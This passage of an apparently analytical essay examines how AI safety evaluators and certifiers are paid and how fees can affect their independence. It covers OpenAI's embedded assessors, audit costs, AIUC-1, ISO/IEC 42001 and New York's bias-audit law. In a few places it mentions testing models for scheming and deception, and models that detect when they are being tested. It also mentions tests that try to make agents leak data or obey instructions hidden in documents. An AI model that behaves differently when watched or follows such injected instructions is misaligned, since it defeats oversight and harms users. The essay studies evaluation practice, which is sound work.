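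Goodfire differs from the other assessors. It sells interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will use its own platform to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. It is again unclear whether OpenAI pays for it. But a fee might not be the largest sum involved, because *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's shareholders still have reason to stay on good terms with a bidder of that size.

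OpenAI's power to delay publication can give it time to fix problems before they become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors include such a period. A report that describes a working attack should wait until OpenAI has fixed the flaw. There is less reason to delay a report that OpenAI's tests are poor at detecting deception, because it would help attackers much less, and a longer delay makes it more likely that OpenAI will have replaced the model before the report appears.

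### The dispute with Apollo

By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

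In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

The dispute is some evidence that Apollo is independent. A for-profit evaluator with products to sell criticised a very large potential customer a few weeks into the work, which is not how a captured evaluator behaves. It's weaker evidence about how Apollo would handle a damaging finding, because complaining about access also protects Apollo by giving it an explanation if the final report is thin.

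### What an audit would cost

Brundage and colleagues, in the January paper on frontier auditing, sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months and looks mainly at one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model, sees a limited amount of internal information, and relies heavily on what the company tells it.
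- **Level 2** takes months at least and also covers the company's practices. The auditor reads internal safety documents, interviews staff in several departments, and repeats some of the company's own tests.
- **Level 3** is a multi-year engagement with full access to the models and authority to look into anything that seems worrying.
- **Level 4** is continuous checking, designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

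The estimated cost is roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for Level 1, $1 million or more for Level 2, and several million dollars a year for the highest level.

These estimates are rough, especially at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 achievable when they wrote and expected Level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given some investment. They judged Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so the top figure is for an assessment that nobody can yet buy. The paper's many contributors also include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who should know what this work costs but whose organisations would be among its suppliers.

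Apollo's pilot, which took six people four months (two person-years), offers a check on the lower figures. If each person costs $300,000 a year including overheads (a guess, and perhaps a low one for this labour market), the staff cost is $600,000, the top of the Level 1 range. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its Hugging Face investigation, and adding a similar amount here would bring the total to $1 million. So the estimates look about right, or a little low.

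These fees are small for the developers. One with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. The same $1 million might pay for three or four specialists at an evaluator, which may have to lay off staff if a disagreement ends the contract.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors from that pressure through mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They also call for urgently exploring alternatives to payment by the audited company. OpenAI's November protocols address conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the four assessors are working under different terms, and confidential contracts like those excerpted in 2025 would prevent disclosure of the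 sums paid.

### A market with very few buyers

An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen potential clients, while an evaluator of ordinary business software could have hundreds. METR has run pilots with five companies.

Suppose Harrow works for four developers that each pay it $1 million a year. If one leaves, it loses a quarter of its income. It would lose only a tenth if it had ten such clients, or if it had the same four plus $6 million a year from donors. A tenth is below the 15% at which accountants' rules start to require safeguards, and a quarter is well above it.

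The share of income matters partly because it affects how much Harrow would lose if someone caught it being lenient. Say Harrow has found something bad at Bellwick, one of its clients. A harsh report raises the chance that Bellwick leaves by 30 percentage points, at an expected cost of $300,000. A soft report keeps Bellwick happy, but there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out and everyone else stops paying Harrow. With four clients, everyone else is worth $3 million, so a soft report has an expected cost of $150,000 and is the better business decision. With ten clients, or four clients and the donors, everyone else is worth $9 million, so the expected cost of a soft report rises to $450,000 and a harsh report becomes the better business decision.

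That calculation assumes the other developers don't mind what Harrow writes about Bellwick. They may well mind, since any of them could be next. If a harsh report also makes each of the others 3 percentage points more likely to leave, the figures change:

| Harrow's yearly income | Share lost if one client leaves | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a soft report |
|---|---|---|---|
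| Four clients at $1 million | 25% | $390,000 | $150,000 |
| Ten clients at $1 million | 10% | $570,000 | $450,000 |
| Four clients at $1 million, plus $6 million from donors | 10% | $390,000 | $450,000 |

Now only donor funding makes honesty the better choice. The probabilities are invented, and other values could change when honesty is the better choice. In general, though, adding clients helps less than one would expect if they all dislike the same thing. Outside money helps more because it comes from people who won't be audited, although they can have other interests, as METR's critics point out. An income cap would treat the last two rows as equally safe.

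There may not be ten frontier AI developers to have as clients. An evaluator that wants more of them has to sell to rival companies that watch each other closely and can easily find out which evaluators are difficult.

There are few sellers too, which gives the evaluators some leverage. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent labs it had worked with (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Two of those three were among the four OpenAI chose in November 2026. Apollo has spent years testing for scheming, partly in joint work with OpenAI, and OpenAI could not replace that experience quickly.

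Safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so an evaluator that bargains too hard may end up with no contract. OpenAI has said it wants to support a diverse group of qualified assessors. More assessors would allow more testing, but each would become easier to replace unless the number of buyers also grew.

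An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. That guarantees some demand, which should make it easier for evaluators to hire. But the revenue threshold is so high that the law will not create many buyers, and because developers commission the audits, they can still replace an evaluator they dislike.

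### FrontierMath

OpenAI's relationship with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows what can go wrong when funding terms are secret. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The following month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It became widely known only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

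Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The score's credibility now depended partly on that promise, which readers had not known about, though no evidence emerged that OpenAI broke it.

Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI's involvement. It promised to disclose funding and data access from the start of future projects, and it prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The problem set is the better change because it lets Epoch check for cheating without having to trust anyone. If a model does much worse on those 50 problems than on the rest, and the two sets are equally hard, that suggests cheating.

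The episode also suggests that a promise like OpenAI's, that payment never depends on results, addresses only part of the concern. OpenAI had the test and most of the answers without the public knowing, so it didn't need to pay Epoch for a good score.

### The case for taking the money

The strongest reason to accept a developer's fee is that the work needs far more people than donors currently pay for. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to leave most of the reading to an AI model. Apollo said it became a company because it could not meet demand at scale as a non-profit. A developer that wants its next model tested before release can also pay for three more testers immediately, whereas a donor may need months to approve a grant.

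Outside assessors can change what a developer does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be harmful, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Because the experiment was expensive, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat it. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations, recorded which ones it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't identify which reviewers were paid. Paying for this kind of criticism is still worthwhile, even if the public would get a more independent verdict from an assessor OpenAI doesn't pay.

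Most of the objections to the November programme were about access. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and an employee with something embarrassing to report would presumably not want the company told first.

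OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Refusing a fee would not have solved any of this. Transluce refused one but said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

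Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, came closer to an objection about payment. He had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on X that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". A contractor answers the question the client asks. That is fine for Goodfire's debugging, where OpenAI itself needs the answer, but it suits an audit badly because the most useful finding may be a problem the client did not think to ask about, or did not want to.

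More money would not settle every doubt about these evaluations either. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Axios describes how some models can detect when they are being tested, which leaves evaluators unsure how the same models would behave unobserved. An evaluator with more staff could run more tests but would still have to show that the results apply to ordinary use.

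## Certificates for companies: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Most companies that sell AI buy a certificate and will never have METR or Apollo working in their offices. They sell chatbots, transcription tools or agents (software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself), and their customers' purchasing departments want some evidence that an outsider has checked the product. These companies far outnumber frontier developers, so a certifier can afford to lose any one of them as a client, and it does much less work for each.

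### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. A certificate attests that the company does these things, not that any model is safe.

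Bellwick could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its patient-records business without an auditor ever sending the model a question. The auditor would look for a limit on leaks, records showing that Bellwick measures them, and evidence that somebody acts when leaks exceed the limit. But Bellwick sets the limit, so if it decided that one leak in 200 conversations was tolerable and wrote down its reasons, it could in principle hold the same certificate as a rival with one leak in 20,000. An auditor might well question such a lax limit, but the standard doesn't set a maximum leak rate.

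The certificate is still useful to a hospital because the auditor can read Bellwick's release records, which the hospital can't. But to find out how often the model leaks, the hospital needs someone to test the model.

### Days multiplied by a day rate

Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. A certificate lasts three years. The certifier does a two-stage initial audit, a shorter surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. It must have a written method for deciding how long each audit should take, and it must record its reasons. According to Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, the applicant first fills in a form about its organisation, which the firm uses to work out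 the expertise, staff and auditor hours the job needs.

The price is roughly the number of audit days multiplied by a day rate. Suppose a certifier charges Bellwick $2,000 a day (an invented rate) and decides that the initial audit needs 15 days, which costs $30,000. If the two surveillance audits take six days each, they add $24,000, and Bellwick pays $54,000 for 27 days of work over the cycle. This is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for the most basic frontier audit.

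These figures are consistent with TrustAI Consulting's *AI Governance FAQ*, which puts the initial audit at $15,000 to $50,000 or more and each yearly surveillance audit at about 40% of that. On those numbers, a full cycle costs between $27,000 and $90,000. TrustAI sells consulting services, so its ranges are only a rough guide.

A certifier can lower its price by accepting a lower day rate, which reduces its profit, or by quoting fewer days, which reduces scrutiny without Bellwick's customers knowing. A rival certifier that offered to do the initial audit in nine days would charge $18,000 instead of $30,000, and the certificate would look the same. The rules on audit time make this harder by requiring certifiers to justify the days they quote, though a client can still choose the certifier whose method produces fewer days.

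Losing Bellwick would hardly hurt the certifier. If the certifier saves half the fee in staff time and travel when a client leaves, a lost surveillance audit costs it $6,000 a year. As one of 500 similar clients, Bellwick supplies 0.2% of the certifier's yearly surveillance income, far below the accountants' 15% threshold. A reputation for being difficult is a bigger risk to such a certifier than one angry client, especially among the consultants who prepare companies for certification and may be asked which certifier to use.

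TrustAI says those consultants charge $50,000 to $200,000 or more, three or four times the price of the initial audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling management-system consultancy because they would end up judging their own advice or hoping to sell more of it. The standard also treats payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality but allows it, as accountants' rules do.

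### Who checks the certifier

An accreditor's assessors examine the certifier's procedures and files and watch some of its auditors at work. They do not normally repeat an audit to check the result, and auditors are likely to be more careful than usual when an assessor is watching. So accreditation is useful evidence that a certifier can do the job properly, but it does not measure how often the certifier's certificates are wrong.

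Certifiers pay their accreditors application fees, annual fees and charges for assessment time. The evaluated firm therefore pays its evaluator here too, but an accreditor that withdraws its approval loses one customer among many, while the certifier may lose the whole business line. Each EU country also has a single national accreditation body, which cannot compete with the others for customers, so a certifier there can't easily move to a friendlier one. In the United States, certifiers can choose among several accreditors.

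However, certifiers don't need accreditation to sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on a sales page has to check who issued the certificate and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer, and many presumably don't.

The market is young. ANAB, an American accreditor, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited the accounting firm Sensiba in May 2025. The British certifier BSI now holds ISO 42001 accreditation from ANAB and from the Dutch and British national accreditation bodies, according to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The page advertises a different certificate, AIUC-1, which those three accreditations do not cover.

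### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, is the METR board member who appears in Bak-Coleman's map of the field.

The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, AIUC-1 certification involves attacking the actual agent. Testers try to make it leak data, obey instructions hidden in a document, or use its tools in unauthorised ways. KPMG (2026), the first of the four largest accounting firms to hold the certificate, announced that its agent had gone through more than 900 technical tests.

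Even 900 tests can't establish that a failure is very rare. If an agent passes 900 independent tests for one kind of failure, its true failure rate could still be about one in 300, because an agent with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. KPMG's tests covered several kinds of failure, which leaves fewer for each. But hostile tests should provoke more failures than ordinary use.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the certification process, which takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor, was the first firm AIUC authorised to assess clients. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards, then work with the client to fix the gaps. AIUC also tests the client's agent. Finally, an assessor such as Schellman audits the evidence.

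The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter. This is a clear advantage over a yearly visit because agents and the attacks on them change quickly. Bellwick could still replace the underlying model the day after a retest, nearly three months before AIUC tests the agent again. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC has not published what happens to a client that fails a quarterly test or how long the client has to fix the problem.

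AIUC-1 has no list price either. Mindgard says the cost depends on the size of the deployment, the assessor the client picks, and how much the client has to fix. Outsiders therefore can't compare what two clients paid for the same work or check whether a better-known assessor charges more.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The client decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. Bellwick could have an agent that books appointments certified, then show the certificate to hospitals that want its agent for reading patient records. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

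### One company, many roles

Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do most of the jobs. AIUC does most of them itself:

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | International standards bodies | AIUC, with a consortium of companies |
| Approves the assessors | An accreditor | AIUC |
| Helps the client fix gaps | A consultant, if the client wants one | AIUC |
| Tests the AI system | Nobody has to | AIUC |
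| Audits the evidence | The certifier | An approved assessor, chosen by the client |
| Issues the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| Arranges insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC, with a partner insurer |

Zack Korman, a security researcher whom Zeltser cites, has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, but some are worse than others. Writing a standard and testing against it need not be a problem if the standard is public and the tests are hard. Helping a client fix its gaps and then testing the result is more troubling, because AIUC would be judging work it had helped with. The ISO rules forbid certifiers from doing this for management systems. A tester that knows the system well may find more problems, but AIUC could have one firm advise the client and another run the tests.

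AIUC's power over assessors is another weak point. The client chooses Schellman, and AIUC decides whether Schellman may assess at all. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor only, with "no upselling or conflicts of interest", and it does leave the advising to AIUC. But an assessor that refused many certificates would annoy its own clients and lose AIUC insurance customers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the accreditor has no such stake in whether a particular company passes.

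Zeltser adds that assessors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports, in which accountants attest to a service company's controls. An assessor that made the same promise for AIUC-1 would have a reason to read the evidence less closely. AIUC's own technical tests offer some protection, because a client can't pass them with well-written documents.

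Companies that sell agents also help write the AIUC-1 standard. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, gave technical advice on it, was the first company to earn the certificate, and bought the first insurance policy based on it. KPMG joined the consortium when it got its certificate. A good standard would be hard to write without the people who build agents, and the consortium also includes large software buyers, such as JPMorgan Chase, that would suffer from a weak one. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each side influences the standard.

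### AIUC's answer

AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest, because if they certify bad agents, those agents will cause losses that hurt AIUC. This would be a strong answer if AIUC really bore the losses. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which issuers pay and which did not pay when the securities they had rated defaulted.

According to Mindgard, AIUC designs the policies, sets their prices and earns commission, but a licensed partner insurer pays the claims. AIUC may also receive a bonus when claims stay low. It therefore loses some income when a certified agent fails, but much less than the insurer does.

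Suppose Bellwick's agent is a doubtful case, with a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim. Bellwick would pay a $50,000 premium, of which AIUC would keep $7,500 as commission, and AIUC would make another $30,000 from the certification. AIUC also stands to earn a $500,000 bonus across all its policies, but a $2 million claim would eliminate it. All these figures are invented.

| | Gain if Bellwick passes | Expected loss | Net |
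|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | $37,500 | $25,000 | +$12,500 |
| Partner insurer | $42,500 | $100,000 | −$57,500 |

The insurer would want Bellwick to fail, while AIUC would do better if Bellwick passed. With a bigger bonus or a smaller certification fee, AIUC would also do better if Bellwick failed, so its incentive depends heavily on the terms of its contract. The insurance is also optional, and if Bellwick takes the certificate without buying a policy, AIUC earns its $30,000 and has no claims to worry about.

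The partner insurer is probably a better safeguard than AIUC's own stake, because it can refuse to renew the arrangement if certified agents keep producing claims. Its claims records could become the nearest thing this market has to a measure of accuracy, though they would accumulate slowly and omit any harm that nobody claims for. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes relying on insurers altogether.

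### The accountants join

In October 2026 AIUC launched a joint offering with a much more authoritative body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which is behind SOC 2. The offering combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, and *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as assurance for AI agents. SOC 2 covers a service company's general controls, such as who can get into its systems, and AIUC-1 covers what its agents do. The partners call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

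This partly answers Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's authority alone. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports work under professional standards and an ethics code, and other accountants review their work, whereas AIUC had nothing comparable. The Journal of Accountancy noted that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has given peer reviewers guidance on finding risks in SOC 2 engagements.

But the AICPA's members will sell the new service, so the institute has an interest in its success. The partnership also doesn't separate the roles in the table. AIUC can still advise a client, test its agent and arrange its insurance, and a respected name on the report may make customers less likely to ask about these combined roles.

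### Fairly Trained: a fee that rises with revenue

Fairly Trained, a much smaller scheme, publishes all its prices. It certifies that an AI company trained its models only on data it had the right to use, such as licensed, public-domain or openly licensed material. The certificate has nothing to do with safety, but it shows plainly how a certifier can charge by the client's size. The following figures come from Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, with the last column calculated from them:

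| Client's yearly revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee on success | Annual fee as share of first-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 | 77% |
| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 | 87% |
| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 | 89% |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 | 92% |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 | 92% |

The scale makes certification affordable for a small music start-up, but small companies still pay a larger share of their revenue than large ones, because the fee rises much more slowly than revenue. A company with revenue of $100,000 or a little less pays about 0.65% of it in the first year. A company with revenue of $1 billion pays $6,500, or 0.00065%, although its training data would surely take longer to review.

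A more serious problem is that the client pays the annual fee only if it passes. If Fairly Trained turns down a large applicant, it keeps $500 and loses $6,000 a year. It may never have let this affect a decision, but accountants' rules ban such fees for audits. At $200 an hour, the $500 would pay for only two and a half hours of reading the company's written submission and asking questions.

Fairly Trained could fix this at no extra cost to successful applicants by charging $6,500 on submission, whatever the outcome. Applicants with doubtful data would then risk more money, and some would not apply. Some honest small companies that were unsure of the rules might not apply either, which is presumably one reason to keep the first payment low.

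### How a certifier can charge for revealing nothing

These prices don't show how much information a certificate contains. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certificate's price can be completely unrelated to the amount of information in it. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) summarise his result in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, a profit-maximising certifier may deliberately blur what it reveals because this increases demand.

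Suppose sellers' quality in a market is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a product of quality 0.7 is worth 0.7 to buyers. Each seller knows its own quality, but buyers don't. A single certifier can discover any seller's quality perfectly and at no cost. It announces in advance what it will charge and what it will publish, and everyone believes it. Buyers compete with one another, so they pay whatever they expect a product to be worth.

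Now the certifier announces a fee of 0.5 for a certificate that states only that the seller bought it. Buyers assume that any seller without a certificate has a quality of 0, so a seller who refuses gets nothing. If every seller pays, the average certified product is worth 0.5, so buyers pay 0.5 for each and the sellers break even. (A fee of 0.499 would leave them strictly better off paying.) The certifier collects the market's entire value, 0.5 per seller, and buyers learn nothing about any seller's quality.

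An honest certificate would earn it much less. Say the certifier publishes each seller's exact quality and charges a fee *f*. Good sellers buy and poor ones don't. Let *t* be the quality of the seller who is indifferent. Sellers below *t* have an average quality of *t*/2, which is what buyers pay for an uncertified product. The indifferent seller gets *t* − *f* with a certificate and *t*/2 without, so:

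t − f = t/2, which gives t = 2f

At a fee of *f*, a share 1 − 2*f* of sellers buy certification, and the certifier earns *f*(1 − 2*f*) per seller in the market. Its earnings are highest at a fee of 0.25, when half the sellers buy and it earns 0.125, a quarter of what it earned by revealing nothing.

The extreme result depends on its assumptions, especially that buyers treat every uncertified seller as the worst. If buyers expected no seller to get certified, an uncertified product would sell for 0.5 and sellers would gain nothing by paying the fee. Real sellers can also prove quality in other ways, such as offering a trial. But the pressure is real when a purchasing department rejects every vendor without a certificate. It is then treating them all as the worst, and vendors will pay for the certificate however little it reveals. Zeltser gives customer demand as the clearest reason to get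 AIUC-1.

Competition among certifiers can overturn this result, and Lizzeri found that it can lead to full disclosure. If a second certifier publishes exact quality and charges 0.1, a seller of quality 0.9 that kept nothing under the old arrangement would keep 0.8 by switching. Every other seller above 0.1 would also switch. The remaining sellers would have an average quality of 0.05, so none would pay 0.5 for the first certifier's certificate.

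That outcome requires buyers to know which certificates are informative. If two certificates look alike to a hospital, Bellwick will buy the easier one, and certifiers will compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Bertomeu and colleagues also doubt that competition always helps. They model disclosures that buyers read imperfectly, such as environmental and social ratings, and their preliminary results suggest that several competing intermediaries may raise the cost of disclosure and reduce the amount of it. They find that ratings can be noisy, expensive and very popular at the same time, partly because a company without one looks bad. They also find that controls on the quality of ratings may reduce the number of companies that buy them, in which case a regulator that counted certificates would mistake an improvement for a failure.

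AIUC-1 certification discloses more than Lizzeri's monopolist would, since its tests provide some information and buyers can ask for the detailed report. But Mindgard calls AIUC-1 the only agent-specific standard with independent certification and adversarial testing, so AIUC currently faces little competitive pressure to disclose more.

### Which sellers need a certificate

Sellers with a strong reputation have less need for outside certification. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) studied 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Sellers could pay an outside company to grade a card, grade it themselves for free, or make no claim about its condition. They paid for grading in only 4% of listings. They were more likely to pay when the card was valuable, and somewhat less likely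 when they had a strong reputation.

Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a model in which a false claim damages the seller's reputation. A seller with more reputation to lose can make believable claims about more expensive cards. With their illustrative numbers, a seller with no reputation should pay for grading if a card is worth more than about 0.29, while a seller with the highest reputation should pay only if it is worth more than 1.

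This would explain why a young company selling expensive contracts to banks might want AIUC-1 more than Microsoft does. KPMG is an exception because it has a certificate despite its famous name, but its reputation is for accounting and it was selling an AI agent. The comparison is limited because the outside company in the model never gives a bad card a good grade, whereas a bad agent can pass an audit. Nobody has measured how often that happens with ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1.

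### The firms that sell AI assurance

Most firms in this market started in other lines of work. BSI already certified management systems, Schellman audited cybersecurity, and Sensiba is an accounting firm. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, sells AI assurance under its own name, combining its existing audit methods with technical staff. Consultants prepare companies for certification, and software companies such as Mindgard sell testing tools. By November 2026, AIUC-1 had at least three approved assessors, after Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation.

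An established firm brings procedures, staff and a name that purchasing departments recognise. The name may let it charge more, but the firm could have earned it by auditing accounts or passwords, which is limited evidence that it can judge an AI agent. BSI uses credentials from other work in this way when it lists its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations on its page for AIUC-1 customers as a reason to choose it. That work does overlap with its AIUC-1 audits, since BSI audits governance and operational controls while AIUC tests the agents.

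A firm that sells several services to one client has more revenue to lose if it displeases that client, which can weaken its independence. Sensiba's practice includes SOC 2, several ISO standards and penetration testing (trying to break into a client's systems with its permission). Suppose Bellwick pays one firm $12,000 for a surveillance audit, $40,000 for a SOC 2 report and $25,000 for penetration testing. If a harsh finding on AI makes Bellwick leave, the firm loses $77,000 a year instead of $12,000. Companies will probably keep buying these services together because it avoids collecting the same evidence three times.

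The suppliers also buy from one another. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced an AIUC-1 certificate after an assessment by the audit firm Schellman. There is no sign that this affected the result. But when auditors use AI tools that other auditors have certified, they share an interest in the public trusting such certificates.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Their report, *Going pro*, is the best direct evidence from people who do this work. Their definitions are stricter than the ISO vocabulary. They call an evaluator "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" only if it has none, as with an auditor appointed by a government. By that definition almost nothing sold in this market is third-party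 assurance, although they accept that the line is often blurred.

The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, an understanding of law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply those skills and who should accredit or certify assessors. Some welcomed standards because they make clear what an assessor has to do. Others had found that standards narrowed the work, which is plausible when a standard lets an assessor finish without testing the model.

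Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of these views are, but the interviewees said that customers who want assurance before they buy, and laws that require it, would make the field more professional.

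## Laws that create a market for AI audits: New York City and California

Companies mostly buy AIUC-1 certificates to satisfy customers. A government can create demand more directly by requiring companies to buy an audit, as New York City did for hiring software in 2021. In 2026, California instead set rules for evaluators without requiring companies to hire one. In both places, the company being assessed still chooses its evaluator and normally pays for the assessment.

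### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), no government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

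The auditor calculates the share of each sex, racial and ethnic group that the tool selected, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.979. American employers often aim for at least 0.8, because under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases a lower ratio deserves investigation.

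Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might well be breaching other discrimination laws.

Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. Because these last restrictions apply only during the audit, someone who recently left the vendor could qualify if they had no role in developing, distributing or using the tool, and so could someone who hopes to join the vendor soon. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

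Employers are legally responsible for the audit, but a vendor can commission one and share it with its customers. Either way, someone who wants a good result picks the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argued that companies should ideally neither select nor pay their own auditors, and criticised New York's proposal for not specifying how auditors would be selected and vetted. It also described an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring tests, in which the company helped decide what questions the auditors would ask.

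The city does not regulate the auditor's fee. A fee that depended on the result would be hard to reconcile with the general requirement that auditors be objective and impartial, but the rules don't explicitly ban one. Nobody has to disclose what an audit cost, so employers have no official prices to compare a quote with.

There are two reasons to expect low audit prices. Most of the required work is arithmetic, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the auditing company Eticas built to do it. Many employers can also rely on the same audit. If a vendor paid $30,000 (an invented figure) for an audit that 60 employers used, the cost would be $500 per employer.

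### How an auditor can help a client

Even when the arithmetic is correct, an audit's result depends on which data the auditor chooses. An employer that already uses a tool can rely on an audit that pools its records with those of other employers, even if those employers were hiring for different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women at one company, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. The auditor adds records from other companies, where the tool selected 594 of 1,800 men and 540 of 1,800 women. The pooled totals are 654 of 2,000 men and 582 of 2,000 women, which raises the ratio to 0.89.

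The rules would allow this, provided the company gave the auditor its own data. The published summary must explain where the data came from, so a careful reader could tell that the auditor had pooled it, but not that the company's own ratio was 0.70.

The auditor also judges whether there is enough real data for a statistically significant audit. If there isn't, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. The auditor can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if it explains why and publishes the group's size and selection rate. There are good reasons for this flexibility. In the city's first example, Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.79, but they are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Still, the flexibility gives auditors several lawful ways to please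 a client.

### Few employers published anything

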